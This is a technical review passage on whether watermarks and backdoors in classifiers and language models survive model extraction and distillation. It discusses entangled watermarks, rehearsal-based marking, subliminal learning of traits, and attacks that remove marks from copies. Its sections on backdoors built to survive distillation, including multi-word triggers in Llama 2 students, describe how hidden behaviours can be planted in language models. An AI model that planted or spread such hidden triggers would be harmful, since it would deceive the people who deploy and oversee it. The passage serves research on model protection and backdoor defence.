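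For the same reason, the 0 percent on CiteSeer may be based on just five answers. It still shows that the mark did not transfer reliably, even to copies about as accurate as the victim. On RomanEmpire the scores vary in small steps, so the owner probably had many triggers. But the copies agreed with the victim on only 60 percent of ordinary items, so poor copying may explain some of the loss.

An untrained network is also a weak baseline. A network trained on the task without a watermark might put most odd items into one large class, and it would score highly if that happened to be the class chosen for the watermark. Comparing against a trained but unmarked network would rule this out.

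SurviveWM, one of the two marks near chance on Computers, was designed to survive copying. Zhao and colleagues retested it on MSRC-9, one of the datasets its inventors had used, where each input is a whole graph. The victim gave the arranged answer on 88.2 percent of triggers. Copies made with the nine attacks that use real graphs gave it on 0 to 15 percent, around the 12.5 percent expected by chance. According to Zhao and colleagues, the inventors' reported success rate of over 90 percent was for the protected model, not a copy.

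According to the benchmark's text, the watermark that scored zero on Computers also vanished on PubMed, but the detailed results give it success rates of 67 to 100 percent for ten of the twelve attacks. An overall survival rate for graph watermarks would therefore mean little, because the rate depends on the graph, the attack and sometimes on one or two triggers.

Another team has seen a graph watermark disappear completely. *WGLE* (2025), which proposes a different watermark, used an existing scheme called WGB for comparison. The copies were about as accurate as the watermarked network but did not carry WGB's watermark.

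### Attackers who send other inputs

Most of these experiments give the attacker either the victim's training inputs or other examples from the same dataset. Few real attackers would have inputs that match the task so closely, and if they use other inputs, the watermark may transfer to their copy of the model.

When Lukas and colleagues tried the method of Orekondy and colleagues, which queries the victim with photographs unrelated to its task, almost all the watermarks remained in the CIFAR-10 copies. On ImageNet, the method didn't produce a copy accurate enough to judge. SurviveWM behaved similarly on MSRC-9. Copies made by three attacks that generated their own inputs instead of using real graphs gave the arranged answer on 41 to 47 percent of triggers, far more than copies made by any attack that used real data.

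However, using unrelated inputs does not guarantee that the mark survives. *T2S* (2026) tested five ways of marking a classifier against the same attack. The three that simulate copying while the owner trains the victim model had high success rates in the copies, substantially higher than the other two.

Many of the copies also had the same architecture as the victim, but this is less of a concern. Lukas and colleagues expected a watermark to be less likely to carry over to a copy with a different architecture, and the four trigger watermarks disappeared in their tests whether or not the architectures matched.

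The small scale of the experiments is harder to dismiss. Most of the image datasets contain pictures no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and the sound datasets contain single words or letters. The researchers also trained all the victim models themselves, and none was a language model.

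## When can behaviour unrelated to the task survive copying?

A functionally equivalent copy keeps every trigger response by definition, but exact recovery is not yet feasible for the large models that companies sell. A copy trained in the ordinary way can also pick up a watermark if the queries range far enough beyond the task. *DHBE* (2023), a method for cleaning backdoored networks by distillation, trains a student to agree with its teacher over the entire input space. Without an added restriction, the student also learns the backdoor.

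### Queries that come close to the triggers

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, measured how much the choice of queries matters. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different backdoor, and trained smaller networks on the classifiers' confidence scores. When the queries were 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the backdoors did not carry over. When the queries were generated or unrelated pictures, three to eight of the ten backdoors, depending on the method, carried over with a success rate above 90 percent.

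The table shows some of the results for a data-free attack whose generator looks for disagreements between copy and victim.

| Trigger | Victim | Copy made with generated pictures | Copy made with clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid in the corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Square of 3 by 3 pixels | 98.7% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Noise-like pattern | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Second picture blended in | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
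| Small square in the corner | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| Invisible change to the whole picture | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Such a generator can produce a trigger that the attacker doesn't know about. Once the copy has learned the task but not the trigger, the two models disagree strongly on pictures that contain something like the trigger, so the generator learns to produce them. Another method involved no search and used only patches cut from a single large photograph, yet its copies responded to the corner grid 99.6 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues conclude that a victim's confidence scores can pass on a backdoor even when no query contains the trigger. This fits the earlier result of Lukas and colleagues, whose copies kept almost all the watermarks when the queries were unrelated photographs.

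An owner still can't rely on such behaviour surviving. Triggers spread over the whole picture often failed to transfer, and the corner grid's success rate was only 4.6 percent when the victim was a deeper network. The team also built a countermeasure that steers the training away from suspicious pictures and then unlearns any pattern that changes the copy's output too easily. It cut the success rate of the noise-like pattern from 93.9 to 22.5 percent and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that it could also remove an owner's watermark.

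The attacker also chooses the queries. An attacker with plenty of real photographs for the task has little reason to send anything else, but one with few might send generated pictures, because in seven of the ten tests these produced a more accurate copy than the 10,000 real photographs did.

### Triggers built to survive distillation

Security researchers have designed backdoors that survive distillation because they worry that an attacker could publish a backdoored model and wait for others to distil it. Ge and colleagues proposed an early backdoor of this kind in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021). They trained a stand-in student model during the attack and adjusted the trigger until it also worked in the student.

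An owner could borrow the technique for a watermark, but unmarked models must not respond to a watermark's trigger. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, found that on CIFAR-10 the trigger of Ge and colleagues made a network with no backdoor put 94 percent of pictures in the chosen class. A suspect model could therefore respond to such a trigger without having been copied from the victim. On a selection of 50 ImageNet classes, unmarked networks did ignore the trigger, but planting the backdoor reduced the teacher's accuracy from 74 to 27 percent.

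Wang and Zhao then built a trigger without this flaw. They trained a normal network and computed a faint pattern that shifts its output towards one class but rarely changes the predicted class. They then fine-tuned the network on pictures marked with this pattern, at about a hundredth of the original learning rate and with the last layer frozen. They suspect that fast training keeps a backdoor separate from the task, while slow training ties it to features the network already uses. The students had different architectures and were trained on photographs that were not in the teacher's training data. On CIFAR-10, students trained on the teacher's confidence scores responded to the trigger 93 to 99 percent of the time, against 3 to 5 percent for unmarked models. On the 50 ImageNet classes, they responded 70 to 81 percent of the time.

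The backdoor lowered the CIFAR-10 teacher's accuracy from 90.6 to 88.0 percent, whereas the watermark of Adi and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points. A mark that has to show in ordinary answers can be expected to lower accuracy somewhat, and hard labels would still hide much of the mark.

*INK* (2023) avoids the problem with hard labels by using a natural image feature as the trigger, which ordinary queries already contain. The teacher mislabels these queries, and this passes the backdoor to the student. The students responded to the trigger about as often as the teacher, or more often. Because the labels carry the backdoor, it should survive without confidence scores, but an owner who used this method would have to give some paying customers wrong answers.

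A backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher and activates only in the student, as in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, would spare those customers. Wang and Zhao doubt that the student inherits the backdoor. The attack failed completely when its inventors replaced their optimised trigger with a simple patch, which suggests that the optimised trigger can mislead a network even without a backdoor.

Language models follow the same pattern. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, into a clean Llama 2 using a public set of instructions. The strongest backdoor worked 93.3 percent of the time in the teacher and 2.0 percent in the student, and no student exceeded 6 percent. The trigger words hardly ever occurred in the instructions. The team then built triggers from several words that are common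 separately but rare together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's scores slightly towards the hidden behaviour, and the student learns from these shifts. These triggers worked in students up to about 60 percent of the time, whereas students of clean teachers misbehaved in 10 to 20 percent of cases without any trigger. But the students learned from the teacher's full scores for every token, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't normally get.

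### Traits inherited through shared starting weights

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models through answers unrelated to it. In their main experiment (summarised in Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*), they gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls, by fine-tuning or with an instruction, and had it produce data unrelated to owls, such as lists of numbers. They filtered the data and used it to fine-tune a student, the original model without the preference, which then preferred owls too. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, though Tang and colleagues later found that it sometimes does, but much more weakly.

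Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 percent of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with this preference, the student did so in 91.1 percent, while numbers from an unbiased teacher left the rate at 2.9 percent. In a further comparison, the rate again varied with the kind of query, from 90.8 percent for random numbers to 63.1 percent for gibberish and 34.3 percent for medical questions.

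The effect also occurs in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it doesn't depend on language. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher, sees only random noise, and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs. In Li and colleagues' version, this student classified 75.16 percent of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights scored 9.52 percent, which is about chance.

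### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on a teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights and the teacher has moved only slightly. The proof is short for a network with one output. Let $w_0$ be the shared starting weights and $d$ the change that training made to the teacher's weights. As before, $\varphi(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's answer to a query $x$ then differs from the student's by about $\varphi(x)\cdot d$. With the squared error, one step changes the student's weights by

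$$\Delta w\approx\eta\,\big(\varphi(x)\cdot d\big)\,\varphi(x)$$

To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by $d$:

$$d\cdot\Delta w\approx\eta\,\big(\varphi(x)\cdot d\big)^2\;\ge\;0$$

The product is a square, so it can't be negative, whatever the query is about. If the teacher changed by one small gradient step that trained in a preference for owls, then $d$ points in the direction that increases that preference, and the student's step cannot point against it. If the student starts from different weights, its errors also reflect every other difference between the two networks, and its gradients are different, so the product can have either sign.

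The square can be zero, however, as it is with an orthogonal trigger in a linear model, where $\varphi(x)$ is the query itself. Suppose the shared base model has weights (3, 0), and the owner's mark changes them to (3, 5), so that $d=(0,5)$. For the query (1, 0), both models output 3, so the error is zero and the student's weights do not change, however often the attacker repeats the query. For the query (1, 0.1), the victim outputs 3.5 and the student outputs 3. With a step size of 0.5, the student's weights become (3.25, 0.025), and its distance from the victim falls from 5 to about 4.98.

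The mark may not transfer even if the product is positive. If the owner trains on both the task and the triggers, $d$ mixes the two, so the student can get closer to the victim by learning the task while its answers to the triggers stay the same or get worse. In the backdoored Llama 2 models, the triggers did not transfer even though teachers and students belonged to the same model family.

The theorem also covers only one step and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, does not ensure that later steps continue in the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the digit experiment throughout training. The student's steps were nearly orthogonal to the direction that would improve its digit reading, but 78 percent of the time they had a small component in that direction. Over 100 runs,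 the students averaged 55.28 percent accuracy. When the researchers removed only this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14 percent, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before.

### How dependable is the effect?

In language models, subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student trains. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. The digit students showed the effect without LoRA, so it is not just a LoRA artifact, but an attacker who fine-tunes all of a language model's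 weights may well avoid it.

The trait can also disappear when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changes after training. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student trained under a prompt that named ChatGPT answered "wolf" 97.9 percent of the time under that prompt and 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt. An owner testing a rival's service usually can't choose its system prompt.

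Results differ even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got students of Llama 3.1 to name the teacher's animal almost every time. They also offer an explanation for why teacher and student need to share weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If a meaningful association linked owls to certain numbers, noise should have weakened it. The link is more likely an accident of the particular weights, so a student with different weights does not share it. The test covered only two models and about eight animals.

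An attacker may also be able to remove an inherited trait without knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, showed how in October. They fine-tune the same base model separately on the teacher's answers to several different tasks. The trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills differ from task to task. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change and $S$ for the table of how the changes vary together, their estimate of the trait's direction is

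$$\hat u\;\propto\;S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the changes vary a lot. Removing the remainder suppressed the animal preferences and hardly affected task performance. In November, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified inherited traits from a student's LoRA weights, without the training data.

### What an owner could count on

No published watermark appears to rely on subliminal learning. The closest work is *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026), which tests, among other conditions, whether a generator's weight watermark can be detected in students that start from the same public model. A watermark that relied on this shared start would be useless against a rival who starts from a different model. By contrast, *Asking Back* (2026) found that habits visible in the answers passed to students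 from three unrelated model families.

An owner could count on an unrelated mark only if at least one of these conditions held:

| Condition | Who controls it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The copy agrees with the victim on every possible input, including the triggers | Attacker | The attacker needs agreement only on the task |
| The queries resemble the triggers closely enough to reveal the response | Mostly the attacker | Real task inputs, or filtering of suspicious ones |
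| The mark measurably changes ordinary answers, and the attacker trains on those changes | Mostly the owner | Hard labels, unless the mark changes the labels too |
| The copy starts from the victim's base weights, the queries reveal the mark, and the training method passes it on | Attacker | Another base model, or full fine-tuning |

Only the third condition gives the owner much control, and a watermark that meets it is no longer unrelated to the task, because it works by changing the answers ordinary customers receive.

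## Can a classifier's watermark be tied to its task?

Since 2020, several teams have tried to build classifier watermarks that carry over to a copy trained on the victim model's ordinary answers. Most still use secret trigger inputs, but they train the victim so that its responses to those inputs depend on the same internal features it uses for its task.

### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Jia and colleagues showed that an ordinary watermark leaves its trigger pictures in a separate cluster inside the network. They proposed a method, Entangled Watermark Embedding, that merges this cluster with the real pictures that have the same label. Researchers usually compare later designs with it.

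The owner chooses a source class and a target class that do not look alike. The triggers are source-class pictures with a small pattern added, and the owner trains the network to put them in the target class. The pattern must not make them resemble that class, because an unmarked network would then put them there too. A horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1, for example, makes it look like a 7. The owner calculates how strongly each pixel affects the entanglement between triggers and real pictures, and puts the pattern where the effect is largest. The owner can also adjust the finished triggers slightly, mainly to make an unmarked network less likely to assign them to the target class.

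The method measures entanglement with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Take $N$ pictures in two groups, the triggers and real members of the target class. Let $v_i$ be the list of numbers with which one layer of the network represents picture $i$, and $g_i$ the picture's group. The loss is

$$S=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert v_i-v_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

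The fraction is the share of a picture's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group, and the temperature $T$ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. Suppose $T=1$ and a trigger has one other trigger at squared distance 1 and two real pictures at squared distance 9. Its own group then makes up nearly all of its neighbourhood, and it contributes about 0.0007 to the sum. If the real pictures are also at squared distance 1, the share drops to a third and the contribution rises to 1.1. A high value therefore means that the two groups overlap.

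Training should raise this value, so the owner subtracts it from the usual loss:

$$L=H-\kappa\sum_{l}S_l$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy on the labels, $S_l$ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer $l$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of entanglement relative to accuracy. The network trains on several batches of ordinary pictures with $\kappa=0$, then on one batch of triggers and real target-class pictures with $\kappa>0$, and repeats this cycle. Training also adjusts the temperatures. The method needs about half as many triggers as ordinary training pictures, so training takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

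The table gives the results of Jia and colleagues. The attacker again had the victim label its own training inputs, and the success rates again exclude the rate for unmarked models. The accuracy column compares the entangled victim with one that has an ordinary watermark.

| Dataset | Change in victim's accuracy (points) | Success rate, victim | Success rate, copy (± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.12 | 99.90% | 65.68% (± 10.89) |
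| Fashion-MNIST | −0.17 | 87.83% | 58.10% (± 12.95) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | −3.31 | 94.24% | 24.63% (± 17.99) |
| Speech Commands | −0.61 | 96.49% | 41.65% (± 22.39) |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.41 | 25.74% | 18.74% (± 12.30) |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.26 | 67.87% | 21.55% (± 9.76) |

The copies average 38.39 percent, compared with 5.77 percent for the ordinary watermark, and the average loss in accuracy is 0.81 points. Jia and colleagues estimate that an owner could detect even the weakest of these marks with 95 percent confidence using just under 100 queries. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the victim model itself had barely learned the mark.

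The deeper networks in this test, ResNets, pass each block's input straight on to its output. This makes it harder to merge a marked 1 with real 9s when the two have almost no features in common, so Jia and colleagues took the triggers for these networks from another dataset, such as house numbers for the CIFAR classifiers. An entangled trigger therefore does not have to look like a task input.

### Attempts to remove or hide the entangled mark

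On the entangled copies, pruning the units that ordinary inputs rarely activate brought the success rate below 20 percent only after accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points. When the attacker also retrained the remaining units on the victim's answers, the rate stayed around 20 percent after half the units were pruned. Because the victim was itself marked, retraining on its answers could reinforce the mark.

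An attacker who knows the method can also try to reverse it by training the copy to separate suspected triggers from real pictures. Jia and colleagues gave this attacker the trigger pattern and every other setting except the two classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack cut the watermark's success rate from 48.81 percent to 22.82 percent when the attacker guessed the classes wrong and to 6.34 percent when the guess was right. On MNIST, the rate after the attack was 30.14 percent with a wrong guess and 0.08 percent with a right one. Ten classes allow 90 ordered pairs, and trying them all would take more work than most attackers want to do. The protection therefore depends on keeping the pair of classes secret.

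The attacker could instead leave the mark in place and refuse to answer the owner's test queries. Two standard anomaly filters recognised 99.93 and 92.82 percent of the Fashion-MNIST triggers. They also rejected many ordinary pictures, which lowered the copy's accuracy by 7.0 and 8.6 points.

### Why later tests of the same mark disagree

Other teams have since tested Entangled Watermark Embedding on CIFAR-10, with results from almost nothing to almost everything.

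| Test | Inputs sent to the victim | Success rate, victim | Success rate, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Its own training pictures | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| *T2S*, confidence scores | Its own training pictures | 100% | 15.00% |
| *T2S*, hard labels | Its own training pictures | 100% | 0.60% |
| *T2S*, data-free attack | Generated pictures | 100% | 87.40% |
| Xiao and colleagues, two attacks | Mostly unrelated photographs | 99.88% | 99.65% and 99.32% |

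The choice of queries seems to explain most of the difference. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker made 25,000 queries but had only 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, and used photographs of other things for the rest. Unrelated queries like these often transfer a watermark to the copy even when it isn't entangled. In the data-free test, an ordinary added-pattern watermark reached 84.80 percent, nearly as much as the entangled one. The two highest figures are therefore little evidence of how much entanglement contributes.

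Entanglement helps somewhat when the attacker has task pictures and full confidence scores. *T2S* found that on CIFAR-10 the ordinary watermark survived at 1.20 percent and the entangled one at 15.00 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 1.07 and 43.76 percent. With hard labels, the entangled watermark fell to 10.37 percent on Tiny-ImageNet and almost vanished on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if entanglement mostly shifts the scores without changing the top class.

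### Mixed pictures and wide margins

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds triggers from the task's own pictures. Each trigger combines pictures from two classes. For example, it pastes part of a car onto an aeroplane, and the network learns to classify the result as a bird. The classifier must recognise everything in the picture anyway, so the attacker's queries will contain the same features.

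The victim's output for a trigger should also look like an ordinary output. If $x_w$ is a trigger made from pictures $x_a$ and $x_b$, and $t$ is the arranged class, the watermark part of the loss is

$$L_w=\beta_1\big[D(f(x_w),f(x_a))+D(f(x_w),f(x_b))\big]+\beta_2\,H(t,f(x_w))$$

where $D$ measures how far two sets of scores differ. The first part pulls the scores towards those for a car and an aeroplane, while the second pulls them towards "bird". Scores of 0.4 for "bird" and 0.3 for each of the others would be one compromise. Because these aims conflict, an algorithm keeps adjusting their weights during training. A further term teaches the network to answer "car" or "aeroplane" when someone combines the two in any other way, which makes the secret recipe harder to find.

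All the victims gave the arranged answer on every trigger. Copies of the ordinary classifiers gave it on 82.84 percent of triggers on average, with rates from 59.20 percent for one attack on a face recogniser to 97.93 percent for one on CIFAR-10. Lv and colleagues had set the detection threshold at 30 percent by testing clean and marked models. When the copy had a different architecture from the victim, the average was 64.04 percent. In the team's own comparison, Entangled Watermark Embedding reached only 3.37 percent when the architecture changed.

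Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. *T2S* points out that two of the original CIFAR-10 figures, 84.40 and 71.05 percent, come from the same experimental conditions, and reports that the published code gave lower rates than most of those in the paper. Xiao and colleagues measured rates over 99 percent in their copies, again with mostly unrelated queries. They also found that the mark reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 93.55 percent in an unmarked network to 85.93 percent in a marked one.

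Another idea is to move the triggers far from the boundaries between classes. A copy's boundaries are never in exactly the same place as its victim's, so a trigger close to one can easily end up on the wrong side. In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore train the victim to enlarge the margin around each trigger. They report that their watermark survived extraction on several benchmarks and outperformed other recent methods.

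In the CIFAR-10 test by Xiao and colleagues, however, the copies matched 10 percent of the margin-based triggers, the same share as unmarked networks. The mark uses only ten triggers, so this amounts to one match. The victim's accuracy also fell to 73.77 percent, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to a conflict with data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted and flipped versions of each picture. A wide margin around the triggers in the victim seems to be of little use if the copy learns nothing about that region.

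### Rehearsing the theft

None of these methods checks during training whether a copy would inherit the mark. *T2S*, published in June 2026, describes a method in which the owner trains a simulated copy alongside the victim and changes the victim whenever the simulated copy gets the triggers wrong.

Let $\theta_T$ be the victim's weights and $\theta_S$ those of the simulated copy. In each round, the simulated copy takes one step towards the victim's answers on ordinary pictures:

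$$\theta_S'=\theta_S-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{copy}}(\theta_T,\theta_S)}{\partial\theta_S}$$

The new weights $\theta_S'$ depend on the victim's answers and so on $\theta_T$. The owner can therefore calculate how a small change to the victim would have altered the copy's response to the triggers, and adjusts the victim accordingly:

$$\theta_T\;\leftarrow\;\theta_T-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_S')}{\partial\theta_T}+\alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}(\theta_T)}{\partial\theta_T}\right)$$

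$L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the simulated copy's error on the triggers, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the victim's own task. The kernel formula from the theory of distillation shows how the victim's answers to ordinary queries change the copy's output on the triggers. In the earlier example with one query and a kernel value of 0.3 between query and trigger, raising the victim's answer to the query by 1 raises the copy's output on the trigger by 0.3. Rehearsal finds the changes to ordinary answers that most affect the copy's output on the triggers while damaging the task least.

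The default trigger is a pattern that makes an unmarked network more likely to classify a picture as its source class. On CIFAR-10, the pattern strengthens the features of a truck, while the watermark's target label is "frog", so an unmarked network should answer "truck". Unmarked networks answered "frog" 0.32 percent of the time.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked / marked | Copy's success rate, confidence scores | Copy's success rate, hard labels |
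|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05% / 89.54% | 99.87% | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.28% / 70.02% | 95.42% | 68.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.15% / 50.01% | 93.93% | 90.40% |

The rehearsal clearly accounts for most of this result. Without it, the same CIFAR-10 triggers had a survival rate of 3.73 percent. For triggers that mixed two classes, as MEA-Defender does, the rate rose from 31.30 percent without rehearsal to 99.73 percent with it. SSW, an older method, also simulates a copy, but uses it to improve the triggers instead of the victim. Its rate on CIFAR-10 with hard labels was at most 72.40 percent.

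The hard-label results are the most surprising, because a classifier makes few mistakes on its own training pictures, so its labels there should contain little besides the right answers. *T2S* does not analyse which labels carry the mark. The figures also come from the method's designers, who know the simulated copy's architecture and training data. However, they tried other architectures for the real copies, and transformers, a different kind of network from the victim, still inherited the CIFAR-10 mark at 80.53 and 85.20 percent.

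The extra training lasts only a few passes through the data, but calculating how one network's training depends on another's weights takes a lot of memory. A small network for CIFAR-10 needed 4.9 gigabytes and about seven minutes per pass, or 17.6 gigabytes and just over two minutes with larger batches. The designers recommend the method for models of moderate size.

### A mark that needs no triggers

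*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, September 2026) introduced TwinMark, a watermarking method that uses no triggers. It spreads a secret 64-bit message over the victim model's outputs for ordinary pictures, and the owner reads the message by averaging a suspect model's outputs over many such pictures.

A service may sell confidence scores, or it may sell the embedding, which is the list of numbers a network computes for an input before choosing a class. TwinMark marks both. For the scores, it adds a small pattern of increases and decreases to the logits, and the pattern depends on the message and on the class the network has predicted. For the embedding, let $u(x)$ be the embedding of picture $x$, scaled to length one. Bit $k$ is the sign of

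$$s_k=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{x}u(x)^{\top}W_k\,u(x)$$

where the sum runs over $L$ fixed pictures and $W_k$ is a table of numbers derived from the owner's secret key. With two-part embeddings and a $W_k$ that has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the bit is positive if the first part of the embedding is typically larger than the second. Training nudges the network until most of the 64 signs spell out the message.

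An unrelated model should get about 32 of a mark's 64 bits right by chance. In tests on CIFAR-100 with ten victims, copies trained on the victim's scores got about 57 bits right in the logit mark, and copies trained on its embeddings got about 62 right in the embedding mark. The owner could detect the matching mark in every copy at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Copies trained on one output matched the other output's mark only at chance, which is direct evidence that a mark passes only through the output the attacker trains on. The marks also transferred to 39 of 40 copies that used four other architectures.

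Marking lowered the victim models' accuracy by 1.3 points. In copies trained on embeddings, it also lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the embedding by 4.4 points. The logit mark requires full scores, and Karim and colleagues make no claims about hard labels. The embedding mark depends on the order and direction of the coordinates, so an attacker can hide it by rotating them without losing any information.

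### Removing the mark after copying

A thief can modify the copied model before selling it. Xiao and colleagues argued in November 2025 that watermark designers had underestimated this threat, because they tested against removal methods that were built for ordinary backdoors and work badly on entangled watermarks.

To compare marks, they first put a number on entanglement. Let $m_l$ be the average representation of the triggers at layer $l$, and $d_l$ the average representation of the task inputs. Their measure is the smallest cosine similarity at any layer:

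$$E=\min_l\frac{|m_l\cdot d_l|}{\lVert m_l\rVert\,\lVert d_l\rVert}$$

Entanglement is 1 if the two averages point the same way at every layer and 0 if they are orthogonal at any layer. Across several watermarks and backdoors, higher entanglement went with better survival in the copy, and survival dropped sharply below 0.3. Even a plain sticker in the corner of a picture survived well when its entanglement was high.

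They also give a theorem that this measure sets a minimum for the kernel between triggers and task inputs, so an entangled mark should resist removal as well as survive copying. The proof assumes that the contributions of different layers never cancel. That is true when a picture is compared with itself but not when two different pictures are compared, so the theorem is better read as a reason to expect a connection than as proof of one.

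Their removal attack briefly retrains the copy to move its class boundaries in the regions where triggers probably lie. The attacker needs some task data, 5 percent of the training set in the CIFAR-10 tests, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The table shows the results for copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers, including those marked with the team's new watermark. An unmarked classifier had 93.55 percent accuracy.

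| Watermark | Accuracy of marked victim | Copy's success rate | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled Watermark Embedding | 91.98% | 99.65% | 5.88% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93% | 99.20% | 4.76% |
| Margin-based | 73.77% | 10.00% | 2.00% |
| Ordinary backdoor with a blended picture | 93.55% | 39.44% | 2.81% |
| Class-feature watermark | 93.26% | 91.20% | 65.60% |

Removing either of the two entangled marks lowered the copy's accuracy by less than one point. The paper's main claim is that the attack lowers watermark success rates by at least 88.79 percent. That number matches the smallest drop, in percentage points, among the marked CIFAR-10 victim models, whose weights the attacker already had. The success rates for the copies with entangled marks fell further, by about 94 points each.

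One of the eight earlier removal methods the team tested, which shifts the network's final features, left 5.31 percent of the entangled mark and 5.20 percent of MEA-Defender's, and lowered accuracy by about two points. The claim that earlier methods fail is therefore too strong, at least for copies. Karim and colleagues also describe MarkErase, a 2025 method that suppresses entangled marks while the attacker is still making the copy.

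TwinMark has a similar weakness. Four of five removal methods erased its logit mark from all ten copies. They also lowered accuracy by at least 11 points, but unmarked copies lost as much, so the drop came from the methods' crudeness and not from the mark's ties to the task. The embedding mark survived all five methods, but none of them retrained the part of the network where the owner reads the mark.

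### A watermark made from a whole class

The attack by Xiao and colleagues exploits the way most triggers are made. The owner alters a task picture and gives it a different label, so a decision boundary has to separate the original from the altered version. Their class-feature watermark avoids this by using unaltered pictures. For CIFAR-10, the owner collects 150 pictures from ten unrelated classes and gives them all the same label. A network without the watermark should give them many different labels.

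Such pictures would normally form an out-of-distribution watermark, so the owner fine-tunes the network with two extra goals. The first is to raise the cosine similarity between the average representations of marked and ordinary pictures, which ties the mark to the task. The second is to keep the marked pictures close together under the changes that copying is likely to cause. If a later attack pushes them out of their class, they should then all end up under the same new label.

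To test for this grouping, the owner counts either the original label or the label the group is expected to move to as a match. Copies on five datasets scored 81.33 to 97.33 percent before removal. The abstract gives at least 70.15 percent after removal, but one CIFAR-20 copy in the detailed results scored only 64.67 percent. When only the original label counted, the copies scored 56.00 to 73.45 percent. Unmarked models scored 6.67 to 15.39 percent on the more generous two-label count, well below even the lowest of these results.

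Victim models lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy on four of the datasets and 2.7 points on the fifth, which has larger photographs. These are good results for a mark that also resists removal, but they come from the people who designed both the mark and the attack. Neither *T2S* nor Karim and colleagues included the class-feature watermark in their later comparisons.

The choice of queries may also have helped the watermark. For CIFAR-10, at least nine-tenths of the attacker's queries were photographs from outside the task. Their classes did not overlap with those in the watermark, but they were still much closer to it than real task pictures would be. One of the team's control tests also suggests that the queries helped, because a version of the watermark with an entanglement of only 0.04, far below the level at which other marks disappeared, still reached 68.67 percent in copies. An attacker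 with enough real task pictures would be a harder test.

### What does a closer tie to the task cost?

Within any one method, strengthening the watermark usually makes the classifier less accurate. Jia and colleagues trained many networks with different settings and found that each further gain in accuracy weakened the watermark more than the last. In *T2S*, too, giving the task more weight made the classifier more accurate and the watermark weaker.

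The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the method, however. Xiao and colleagues tied the same set of pictures to CIFAR-10 in two ways. With the soft nearest neighbour loss, accuracy fell from 93.70 to 90.13 percent, and the watermark had a success rate of 73.33 percent on the copies. With their direct similarity measure, accuracy fell only to 93.31 percent, the smallest loss among the newer watermarks, and the success rate rose to 92.00 percent. The margin-based network lost almost 20 points of accuracy, yet its watermark did not carry over to copies.

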